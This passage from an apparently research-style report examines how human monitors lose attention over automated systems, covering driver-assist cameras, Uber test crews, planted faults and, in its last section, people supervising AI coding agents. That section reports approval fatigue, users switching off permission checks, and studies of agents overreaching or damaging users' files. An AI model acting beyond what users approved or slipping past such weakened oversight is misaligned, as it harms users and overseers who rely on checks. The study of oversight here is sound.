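In the first two weeks, groups A and B did less of this with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, perhaps because they were wary of it. In the last two weeks they did more than three times as much as before. Group C was distracted for about a third of its time with Pilot Assist from the beginning.

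The researchers couldn't establish why group C was different. Its cars had newer software, and its members drove more than twice as much as those in either of the other groups. Their training had also emphasised the benefits of the automation, while the other groups had heard more about its limits. If the training made the difference, monitors may be less attentive from the first day when a company introduces a system by praising it. But each group had only nine or ten people, so the difference could simply reflect who took part.

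Some of the percentages are based on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, so its 24.7 percent amounts to about nine minutes of distraction among ten people. Nearly all of that was eating, grooming and similar activities, and the group kept at least one hand on the wheel throughout. Group A's overall increase was not statistically significant. Group C also became more distracted when driving by hand, so part of the change may come from getting used to the car itself.

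The trial therefore supports the claim that drivers do other things more often when a car steers for them, but it gives only a rough idea of how quickly this develops. It also doesn't show how many hazards they missed as a result.

### What drivers learn from reminders

A car can only infer attention from the driver's hands or eyes. Some steering wheels, including the one in the Tesla that crashed near Williston, detect turning force (torque), and others detect touch. A camera can track the driver's head or eyes.

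In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how people adapt to a car's reminders to pay attention. They gave 14 drivers with no experience of assisted driving a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Its Autopilot monitored the driver with a torque sensor, although the car also had a camera facing the driver. The first reminder was a silent message and a flashing blue light on the central screen, which lasted up to 15 seconds. If the driver did nothing, the car beeped, then slowed down and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

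Drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles on Autopilot, about one every three miles. They ended 98 percent of these reminders at the silent stage, after an average of three seconds.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stayed silent | 793 | 1,104 |
| Reminders that escalated | 38 | 9 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

After adjusting for miles driven, silent reminders rose by 26 percent and escalated ones fell by 64 percent. Drivers had learned how long they could keep their hands off the wheel and how to respond before the car started beeping. In the seconds around silent reminders, the share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from week 1 to week 4. The shares of time they spent looking away from both the road and the screen, and doing things unrelated to driving, each rose by nine points. They also took their hands off the wheel about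 a second sooner after a reminder ended.

The reminders changed behaviour, but partly because drivers learned to satisfy the sensor. A manufacturer that counted only escalated reminders would have seen a large improvement even though drivers were looking away more. Developers make a similar mistake when they treat a fall in takeovers as proof that a test car is improving.

The torque sensor also produced many false alarms, because it registers force rather than touch. Drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of about half the silent reminders where the video was clear enough to tell. Tesla users interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* complained of the same problem. An inattentive driver could also easily stop a reminder. Drivers ended 14 percent of reminders by turning a scroll wheel on the steering wheel and 3 percent by nudging the steering wheel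 with a knee or another part of the body.

The silent reminder drew drivers' eyes away from the road. They looked at the road for 77 percent of the ten seconds before it appeared, but only 56 percent of the time it was showing, because they turned to the screen to read it. Drivers could notice a sound or a vibration in the seat without looking at the screen.

The 77 percent comes from moments when the car suspected that the driver was not engaged, so most drivers were still watching the road much of the time. Ten of the 14 drivers never had a lockout, and one had 12 of the 16. Lockouts became rarer, which Mueller and colleagues take as a sign that they deter misuse, but the evidence is thin because so many came from one driver.

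The researchers analysed only the periods around reminders, so the study can't show how attention changed over whole trips. They also didn't compare these drivers with people driving by hand. About a third of the silent reminders had no usable data on where the driver was looking, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

### What Ford's gaze camera missed

A camera that tracks a driver's gaze comes closer to measuring attention than a torque sensor does. Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving, has such a camera on top of the steering column and issues a first alert after the driver has looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains how two fatal crashes in early 2024 exposed weaknesses in this approach.

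In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mustang Mach-E on BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed its driver. A car ahead of the Ford had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda, much as the lead vehicle did in Victor and colleagues' experiments. But the Ford's driver was mostly looking at the infotainment screen. The camera recorded his last five seconds:

- 1.4 seconds on the screen, then 0.4 on the road
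- 1.6 seconds on the screen, then 0.4 on the road
- 1 second on the screen, then 0.2 on the road

Ford's five-second countdown restarted each time the driver glanced at the road, although no glance was long enough for him to recognise the danger. He received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB calculated that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. A similar countdown would also not have triggered an alert for most of Rafaela Vasquez's downward glances before the Tempe crash.

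In Philadelphia eight days later, another Mach-E on BlueCruise was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone when it hit a stationary car and pushed it into a second one. The drivers of those two cars died. The camera recorded the Ford's driver looking towards the windshield for the five seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that she was impaired by substance use and had probably been using her phone.

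Investigators tested the camera by having a man sit in the same model of car and hold a phone above the steering wheel. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield". The camera was mounted too low to show that the phone was blocking his view.

Ford's spokesperson responded that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise and that alcohol was a key factor in the crashes, according to the news site ArcaMax. Alcohol impairment complicates the Philadelphia case. In San Antonio, however, the NTSB found that the Honda's driver was impaired, while the Ford's driver was distracted and relied too much on the automation. The lack of a defect isn't very reassuring either, because it means the countdown restarted as Ford designed it to.

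The NTSB wants cameras to assess a driver's glances over a longer period. The European New Car Assessment Programme, a safety rating scheme, already requires this for its top ratings. Such a system might have detected the pattern in San Antonio, but it would need another way to detect a phone held in the driver's line of sight to the road. It also wouldn't help a driver who sees an obstacle and expects the car to avoid it.

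### Tesla's supervised system in 2025 and 2026

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does more of the driving than Autopilot, including changing lanes and obeying traffic signals, but the driver must still watch the road. According to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), some people now do nearly all their driving with it. They have much more time to get used to its good record than the volunteers in the month-long trials.

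Tesla has also been relaxing its demands on drivers. In August 2025, the company or its representatives said that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and that later versions would have fewer "nags". Tanya Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, quoted these statements in a letter to Tesla. She was also concerned about a feature that suggested FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy, even though Tesla's manuals require drivers to be attentive.

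In December 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the latest version of FSD would allow drivers to text, depending on the surrounding traffic, according to Stocktwits' *Tesla Faces Tough Questions From US Regulator As FSD Probe Widens*. Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every US state. Relaxing the alerts in easy traffic makes some sense if the car can detect when it needs help, but it is much riskier if the car can't detect its own failures. The month-long trials used older systems, so they can't show how drivers respond to the change.

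In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas after more than 50 reports of traffic violations with FSD in use. Some drivers had reported that the car moved into an opposing lane with little warning, and NHTSA said it would assess whether they had enough time to respond. If they didn't, paying closer attention would have only partly helped. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a separate investigation into cars that don't warn the driver when poor visibility degrades their cameras, because they fail to detect the problem. The agency expanded that investigation to 3.2 million cars in March 2026.

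Some drivers have stopped supervising altogether. In September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, asked the government to act after NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he also asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards with drivers who block the cabin camera or wear sunglasses or hats. The videos suggest that the safeguards can fail, but not how often, because nobody knows how many sleeping drivers go unfilmed.

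On the night of 13 October 2026, a Tesla entered a section of Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California, that police had closed with flares and cones after an earlier crash. It hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver told police he had fallen asleep while using Full Self-Driving, and investigators said he was not drunk, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*.

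News reports disagreed about whether police had confirmed that FSD was on. EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers* (2026) adds that either the driver or the car seems to have braked one or two seconds before impact. There is good reason to wait for the car's data. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that, after a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator.

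The driver who crashed near Fairfield may have been short of sleep, so even if FSD was on, the crash would not show that its good record made him complacent. But a car that steers itself can make falling asleep less noticeable, because it stays in its lane and the driver may sleep until the car encounters something it can't handle.

Tesla's marketing may also affect how closely people supervise. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, but kept the old name in the United States. The following month, Musk promoted FSD as a way for older people to travel more safely. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, points out that the fine print requires the 93-year-old in Tesla's advertisement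 to watch the road, and that the people who most need the system may be the least able to supervise it.

### Whether assisted cars are safer anyway

Supporters of these systems can accept all this evidence and still argue that assisted driving saves lives, because a distracted driver in a car that avoids most hazards may be safer than an attentive driver in a car without assistance.

Suppose the car handles 90 percent of the hazards a driver would otherwise face, but the driver becomes five times as likely to miss each of the rest. Crashes fall by half, because 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the car handles only 70 percent, the same loss of attention increases crashes by half, because 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. This assumes that the car creates no new hazards, which NHTSA's investigation into traffic violations gives some reason to doubt.

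Tesla says FSD is far safer than human driving. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind this claim "weak and misleading". Simple comparisons of crashes per mile are hard to interpret because drivers tend to use assistance on highways, which have the lowest rate of fatal crashes of any type of road, and may take over when conditions get difficult. Assisted cars also often have automatic emergency braking, which prevents crashes even when a person is steering.

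Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that BlueCruise has covered a billion hands-free miles. Human drivers average roughly one death per 100 million miles, which would mean about ten deaths over that distance. The two BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated killed three people. The lower count may not mean that BlueCruise is safer, because the average includes driving on more dangerous roads, and there may have been other BlueCruise deaths that the NTSB did not investigate.

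The NTSB thinks the federal data on crashes involving assisted cars are probably incomplete. Ford's system for sending data from its cars didn't report whether an airbag had gone off. In the San Antonio crash, the car's BlueCruise module failed to record the crash, and in the Philadelphia crash, the module saved only the last two seconds before impact. Investigators needed Ford's help to confirm that BlueCruise was on.

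A fair comparison would have to count all serious crashes, including those soon after the driver takes over, and the miles driven with and without assistance. It would also have to match similar drivers and cars on the same types of road, at the same times of day and in the same weather. In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report both crashes and miles driven with automation on. The NTSB now also wants new cars to notify the manufacturer of crashes automatically and to record whether assistance was on and what alerts the driver received.

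The strongest test would be an experiment in which a manufacturer activates assistance in a random selection of otherwise identical cars and compares all crashes in the two groups, including those during manual driving. The manufacturer could also vary how strict the reminders are, to find out whether making drivers look at the road more prevents crashes. Crashes are rare, so the experiment would need a large fleet. Ford could run such an experiment in 2027, when it plans to introduce a more capable version of BlueCruise that still needs a driver's supervision, according to Levin, in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*.

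## Crew, shift and task changes meant to keep monitors attentive, 2018 to 2026

A company that employs its monitors can decide how many of them sit in each car, how long they watch and what else they do in the meantime, whereas a carmaker can do little about its customers' attention except remind them to watch the road. Uber changed all three after the Tempe crash. Researchers have tested some of these changes separately, mostly in other settings. They have also tested two more ambitious ideas: giving the automated task back to the monitor from time to time, and planting faults to see whether the monitor catches them.

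### Uber's reforms of December 2018

Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018, nine months after the crash. Under the new arrangements described by the NTSB, each car again carried two employees, now called "mission specialists". The one in the driver's seat only watched the road and took over when necessary. The other logged unusual events on the tablet and acted as a second monitor. Employees could spend at most four hours of a shift in the driver's seat and had to take a break after two. Before the crash, Uber had allowed ten hours and required a break only after four and a half.

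A new camera tracked the driver's attention. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, a chime sounded and the system sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video and decided whether to act. This also made the supervisor's job easier, because flagged clips are much more likely than random video to show a real lapse. Someone who checks random video seldom finds anything, and so has much the same trouble staying attentive as the drivers do.

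How much the chime helps depends on how long "several seconds" is. Rafaela Vasquez's last downward glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five. A three-second limit would have left her a little under two seconds to see Elaine Herzberg and brake in time, while a chime set to five seconds would have sounded as she looked up anyway. With either limit, the system would have detected her 26.5-second glance more than 23 minutes before the crash, but this would have prevented it only if a supervisor had seen the report and contacted her in time.

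The new limits on driving time would not have affected her, since she had been driving only about 45 minutes. The two-hour limit is as long as the whole session in Norman Mackworth's clock test, where detection had already dropped by the second half-hour. With two people in the car, Uber could have had them swap seats every half-hour at almost no cost.

Some of the reforms made the driver's attention less important. Uber tested on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph. Associated Press' *Uber resumes autonomous vehicle tests in Pittsburgh* (2018) adds that the cars would go out only on weekdays, in daylight and in decent weather. With the braking force police measured in Tempe, a car can stop from 25 mph in about 23 feet, a third of the distance it needs from 44 mph. Volvo's automatic emergency braking was also on.

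The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the live monitoring had begun to address Uber's poor oversight. That is a reasonable view of the design, but no one could tell from Uber's later record which reform had worked, because the company had changed the crews, shifts, cameras, training, software, speed and route all at once. A few cars on a slow one-mile loop would also probably have had few serious incidents anyway.

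### Fatigue programmes for test drivers

Before the crash, Uber had no dedicated policy on fatigue. Waymo later published a detailed one, *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022), which sets out how the company tries to prevent, detect and reduce fatigue among its test drivers. It covers "passive fatigue", which comes from having too little to do, as well as fatigue from lack of sleep.

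The programme has five parts, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022):

- Drivers receive continuing education on how to avoid fatigue and recognise it.
- They regularly rate their own alertness in an online survey, which Waymo says is not meant for judging their performance.
- A camera system looks for signs of fatigue. It can alert the driver with a tone, a flashing light and a vibrating seat, and send live video to staff elsewhere.
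- During monotonous stretches, the car gives the driver small tasks.
- Schedules allow for breaks and time off, and a driver who is too tired to drive can do other work that day.

*Systems And Methods For Detecting And Dynamically Mitigating Driver Fatigue* (Hutchings, Mercay and colleagues, 2020), a patent application Waymo filed in December 2018, describes how small tasks might keep a driver attentive. In one example, when a driver has not interacted with the system for 20 minutes or 10 miles, a voice asks the driver to press a particular button, such as "volume up". If the driver doesn't respond correctly within about ten seconds, the system asks again. After a second failure, it may alert a dispatcher, sound an alarm or vibrate the seat. Drivers who respond slowly or make mistakes get more frequent requests, and the system holds requests back when the driving needs the driver's full attention.

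This timing is meant to avoid the problem in the 1993 experiments, where other tasks drew people away from the gauges they were supposed to watch. But pressing the right button shows only that a driver is awake and listening. Someone watching television on a phone could do it without looking up. The example limit of 20 minutes may also be too long. In Tempe, the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when it hit Herzberg. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025), a test-track study of a voice assistant that starts conversations with drivers, used just seven three-minute laps of a dull circuit to try to induce passive fatigue.

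CleanTechnica reports that Waymo, drawing on more than ten years of road testing, found education and monitoring insufficient without the extra tasks. The evidence comes from real operations, but the analysis is Waymo's own, and CleanTechnica gives no figures. Waymo's Francesca Favaro told Axios in *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) that cameras alone were not the solution and that drivers needed frequent breaks and regular self-assessments.

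SAE International's guidelines of March 2015, three years before the Tempe crash, covered how to train and oversee test drivers, but the NTSB notes that they set no performance criteria. A company could therefore follow them without knowing what share of failures its drivers missed. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's later advice puts more emphasis on choosing drivers who expect the system to fail.

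#### Rested operators who did not look

A Swedish study, *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025), suggests that preventing fatigue is not enough to keep operators attentive. It covered all eight safety operators of a shuttle service in Linköping. The employer had handpicked them from its bus drivers for their health and dedication, and they could take short breaks when needed. Over two months, 27 percent of their shifts followed less than six hours' sleep, but they rated themselves as sleepy on only about 1 percent of shifts.

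In a separate part of the study, the operators wore eye-tracking glasses during the first and last hours of a shift. The researchers chose six places on the route, such as junctions and bus stops, and decided in advance where an operator needed to look at each one. The operators failed to look left 21 percent of the times they should have, right 38 percent and behind them 58 percent. They also spent 3 percent of the time looking at their phones, although some of their work involved the phone.

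The operators divided their glances in almost the same way in both hours, so tiredness from the shift probably doesn't explain the pattern. They had been running the shuttles for over a year, and the researchers suspect that they had come to rely on the technology. They may also have seen some things in their peripheral vision, and the study did not compare them with people driving a shuttle by hand, so the percentages are not miss rates. But they show that even at a good employer, alert, well-rested monitors can fail to check where a hazard might be.

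Waymo's patent application describes how software could use the car's planned route and the objects around it to work out where an attentive driver should be looking, then compare that with where the driver actually looks. Such a system could flag a driver who stares straight ahead at a junction, whom an ordinary camera would classify as attentive.

### Why two monitors may not halve the misses

In theory, adding a second monitor should cut misses by well over half. Suppose one person misses 30 percent of failures. If a second person is equally good and their misses are unrelated, the pair misses only 9 percent. But if each relaxes because the other is there and starts to miss 55 percent, the pair misses about 30 percent, no better than one person alone. Their misses are also likely to be related, since both have seen the same good record and may find the same failures hard to spot.

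Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews in a flight simulation with an automated aid were as likely as people working alone to miss problems the aid failed to report, and to follow the aid when it was wrong. Training about these errors made people less likely to follow bad advice but did not help them notice unreported problems, which is what a test driver mostly has to do.

One reason may be social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when it is shared. It is worse when nobody can tell who contributed what, and when a partner seems to be doing well. Cymek and Manzey (2022) had two people check the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

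The partner can also be a machine. Cymek and colleagues (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first, with the defects marked. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images, but the robot missed five defects in the last 80. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five, while those working after the robot found 3.3, so they missed about twice as many.

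Both groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered about 90 percent of its surface. The students with the robot seem to have looked without taking in as much, like those in the life-support simulation who opened every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. The students with the robot also said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. The evidence is not strong, because the groups were small and the difference seems to be significant only on a one-sided test. Complacency could also have produced this result, since the robot had made no mistakes for about an hour.

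Even so, the robot and students together found about 94 of the 96 defects, assuming the students kept the robot's correct marks, while students working alone found about 77. A second check can therefore be well worth having even if the person doing it becomes less careful, but a company shouldn't count on the 9 percent that the simple calculation gives.

Two people in a test car can see each other, unlike the pairs in these experiments. The Uber operators fired for taking photographs said they would not have done so with a colleague beside them. A second person may therefore do more to prevent deliberate phone use than to catch failures that the driver overlooks. Uber could have investigated this by comparing phone use in its video from before and after it removed the second operator.

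A company can also reduce loafing by making each person's contribution visible. If each monitor had a button for reporting odd behaviour and could not see the other's reports, a supervisor would know who had noticed what. The developer could then use the overlap between their reports to estimate how many problems both had missed, a method ecologists use to estimate fish populations.

### Returning control at intervals

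The 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues used the same three tasks as their 1993 work, with a computer normally watching the engine gauges. Volunteers worked for three half-hour sessions. In one group, everyone took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then handed them back. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. In the control groups, the computer watched the gauges throughout.

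All the groups caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that had taken over the gauges caught significantly more. The benefit remained in the later part of the experiment, another 40 minutes, but the researchers did not test whether it would last a week.

The volunteers may have improved because ten minutes of finding every malfunction themselves reminded them what one looked like or how often the engine had problems, or simply because it broke up a dull routine. The reason matters for test cars because a test driver who takes the wheel for ten minutes practises steering and reading traffic, rather than detecting faults as the volunteers did.

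The Swedish shuttle operators spent about 40 percent of their working days driving a city bus or tram by hand, yet they often failed to look where they should have when supervising a shuttle. This is only weak evidence against mixing manual driving with supervision, since they drove a different vehicle on different days. A developer could test the idea properly by having some drivers take over for ten minutes in every hour and comparing their glances afterwards with those of drivers who do not. The test would mean fewer automated miles and more handovers, which carry some risk.

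Returning control only to people who are monitoring poorly would waste less time, but the company would first have to identify them. The researchers could do this easily in the experiment because they had created every failure, whereas nobody has a list of the failures a driver missed on the road.

### Planted faults

Airports address this problem with threat image projection, in which X-ray machines occasionally add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

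Planting fake threats should help by making threats less rare and by giving screeners feedback, which they would hardly ever get from real bombs. If one item in 1,000 contains a real threat and planted ones raise the total to one in 100, the hit rate in the earlier signal detection example rises from 21 to 49 percent when misses and false alarms count as equally bad. In the European Union, screeners who score too low have to take extra training, which gives them a reason to avoid misses even when a miss would harm nobody.

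The second benefit is that the airport can measure the miss rate, because it knows how many threats it planted. To check how good this measure is, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags.

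Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests, with the odds of passing rising by almost half for each standard deviation increase in their score. But the screeners as a group caught only 79 percent of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images. Their hit rate for planted images rose from below 90 percent to above it during the study. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, since the airport had only about 1,000 in each of its two libraries and had to replace just a tenth of them a year. In earlier research at another airport, screeners thought about a third of planted images looked unrealistic.

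#### Correcting the record

A developer could use planted faults to correct a trial's record in the same way. Suppose it plants 30 faults and the monitor catches 21, a hit rate of 70 percent. If the monitor also recorded 14 real failures, the likely total is

14 ÷ 0.7 = 20

so about six failures are missing from the record. These are the numbers from the middle phase of the earlier invented example.

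Thirty planted faults give only a rough estimate of the hit rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 52 to 83 percent. That puts the number of real failures between about 17 and 27. This range is too narrow, because luck also affects how many real failures a monitor catches. Even if the hit rate were exactly 70 percent, 14 catches would be consistent with about 15 to 27 failures.

Planting more faults would make the estimated hit rate more precise but would not remove this second kind of uncertainty. A developer would need about 320 planted faults to measure a hit rate of 70 percent to within five points either way. At one fault every two hours, that means 640 hours of watching. The developer could spread the faults over many drivers, but would then learn only the drivers' average hit rate. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needed about 100 planted images per screener to compare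 screeners roughly, and considerably more if low scores were to have consequences.

The correction can also mislead in other ways:

- If planted faults are easier to spot than real ones, the correction is too small. Suppose monitors catch 90 percent of planted faults but only 79 percent of real ones. Out of 100 real failures, they record 79, and the correction raises this to 88, so 12 failures are still missing.
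- A developer can plant only the kinds of fault it has thought of, whereas one purpose of a trial is to find the others.
- If the monitor recorded no failures at all, dividing by the hit rate still gives zero. The developer then has to use the hit rate to work out how high the failure rate could be, as in the earlier calculation for a spotless record.
- Monitors may learn to look for the tests instead of real failures. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the machine has indicated that it contains no planted threat. They recommend frequent covert tests as well, partly because these make screeners expect real threats.

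#### The difficulty on a road

Planting a realistic fault is riskier in a test car than in baggage screening, where the bag can wait while the screener decides. A developer would have to make the moving car drift out of its lane or brake late near other people. If the driver missed the fault, the software would have to correct it, and the trial is being run because nobody yet knows how far to trust the software.

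The developer could plant faults on a closed course instead, but drivers there would expect to be tested and would probably pay more attention. It could also plant harmless mistakes on public roads, such as a missed turn or an indicator that stays off. These would show whether the driver was following what the car did, but would be weaker evidence of whether the driver would notice a pedestrian whom the software had misclassified. Drivers used to planted faults might also mistake a real one for a test and hesitate. To avoid this, a planted fault should require the same response as a real one, with no penalty for stepping in.

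Developers may do better to test attention with events that already happen on the road, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. The car's log records when the pedestrian was there, and a camera can show whether the driver looked that way. Ahlström and colleagues did something similar by hand at their six chosen places. This method needs no faults and puts nobody at extra risk, and a busy street would supply hundreds of tests a day. But it measures only whether drivers look, and in the test-track experiments with highly reliable automation, 28 percent of drivers hit an obstacle while looking straight at it.

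### Evidence from working monitors

Planted faults have the best evidence from real operations, but mainly as a way to measure performance. Buser and colleagues showed that screeners' scores on planted images predict how well they find real prohibited items. The study did not show that planted images improve detection, because every screener in it saw them.

The evidence for the other remedies is weaker. The experience of the Swedish operators suggests that good selection and scheduling can keep monitors awake, but they were not compared with a group working under worse conditions. Gaze alerts have been used on public roads for years, but mostly in customers' cars, where drivers partly learn to avoid setting them off. Uber put a second monitor in every car, but the controlled comparisons were done in laboratories, and they suggest that a second monitor helps less than it appears to. The evidence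 for returning control at intervals comes entirely from a simulation.

A developer with a few dozen test cars could test crew and shift arrangements within months. It could randomly assign drivers to work alone or in pairs, or to change seats every half-hour or every two hours, and compare how often they failed to look at pedestrians near the car's path. To protect the public, it should start everyone on the stricter arrangement and relax it for some drivers only on quiet, slow routes.

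## People supervising AI agents, 2024 to 2026

Most people who supervise a coding agent work alone while doing their own job, whereas a company can put two people in a test car and have them swap seats every half-hour. Agent supervisors usually have more time to think than a test driver, because the agent pauses until they respond, but they may get hundreds of permission requests in one session, and the agent can write code faster than anyone can read it.

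Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed developers and found four ways of supervising an agent: setting limits in advance, planning the work together, watching the agent as it works and reviewing the result. Many people combine them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 69 percent said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, and 52 percent said they check the result afterward.

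Approval prompts are mainly a defence against agents doing something harmful, such as deleting files. Reviewing finished work is the main defence against agents writing code that doesn't do what it should.

### Approval fatigue

Some users admit to approval fatigue, the inattention that sets in after many prompts. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them and 21 percent approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a figure the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

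In its account of building Claude Code's automatic check, Anthropic wrote that users accepted 93 percent of prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's figure had risen to the 97 percent mentioned earlier, so the share of refusals had more than halved. A rate that high doesn't prove inattention. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who refuses every dangerous one and no others will approve 99.9 percent.

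To find out what people miss, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6 percent) refused the command. The fall in refusals over a session, described earlier, comes from this experiment.

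Anthropic was arguing for replacing approval prompts with its own automatic check. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. The decline over a session also has another possible explanation. Testers who click through prompts without reading them reach their fiftieth sooner, so the late group may have included more people who were careless from the start.

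An independent experiment found much better detection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user wanted. People who saw a prompt for each action stopped 142 of 238 overreaching actions, or 60 percent, more than four times the share in Anthropic's test. The difference fits the earlier finding that people miss more when targets are rare, since more than a third of Yan's actions were overreaching, while Anthropic's testers met only one dangerous command per session. But the two experiments also used different actions, and Yan's participants had far fewer prompts to read.

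Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. It also found that 62 percent of users had at some point switched the checks off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. The 97 percent approval rate covers only the prompts that people see, so they examine an even smaller share of the agent's actions than that rate suggests.

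*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. These are all reports of damage, so they don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong. In 31 cases, the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script does, so even an alert user would have trouble judging it without opening the script.

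Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users also seem to interrupt often when an agent finishes its plan and starts carrying it out. In the real coding sessions analysed in *SWE-chat* (2026), that step made up 0.1 percent of all the agents' actions but 14.7 percent of final ones. People evidently will read and object when a decision is easy to understand and doesn't come up every few seconds. But many of these objections are probably about what the user wants rather than about danger, so the rejection rate doesn't show that people catch harmful plans.

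### Whether experienced users supervise better

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on how supervision changes with experience. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

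Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving every step and intervene when something needs attention. That is plausible, and would be a sensible way to deal with hundreds of harmless prompts. However, the figures are better evidence that experienced users stop approving every step than that they intervene when something needs attention.

An interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught a mistake. Anthropic found that in 32 percent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14 percent the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that new users started with manual approval because it was the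 default. Users who approve each step can object by refusing one, so part of the increase in interruptions may come from experienced users raising the same objections by interrupting instead.

The people with 750 sessions are also unusual. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results the following February, so people with that many sessions must have averaged about five a day. They may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The figures don't show whether the people who approve everything automatically are the same people who interrupt more.

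Two other findings from Anthropic point towards less supervision. Its own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 but only 3.3 times in December. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so the staff may have had less to correct. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Approving each step is less practical on complex tasks because they have more steps, but mistakes in them may also be harder to spot.

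Automatic approval also removes the supervisor's main advantage over a test driver, which is that the agent waits for permission before acting. A harmful action now goes ahead unless the user notices it in time. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes. A user who tried to watch a turn that long could easily suffer a vigilance decrement, and one who did other work in the meantime might miss the harmful action.

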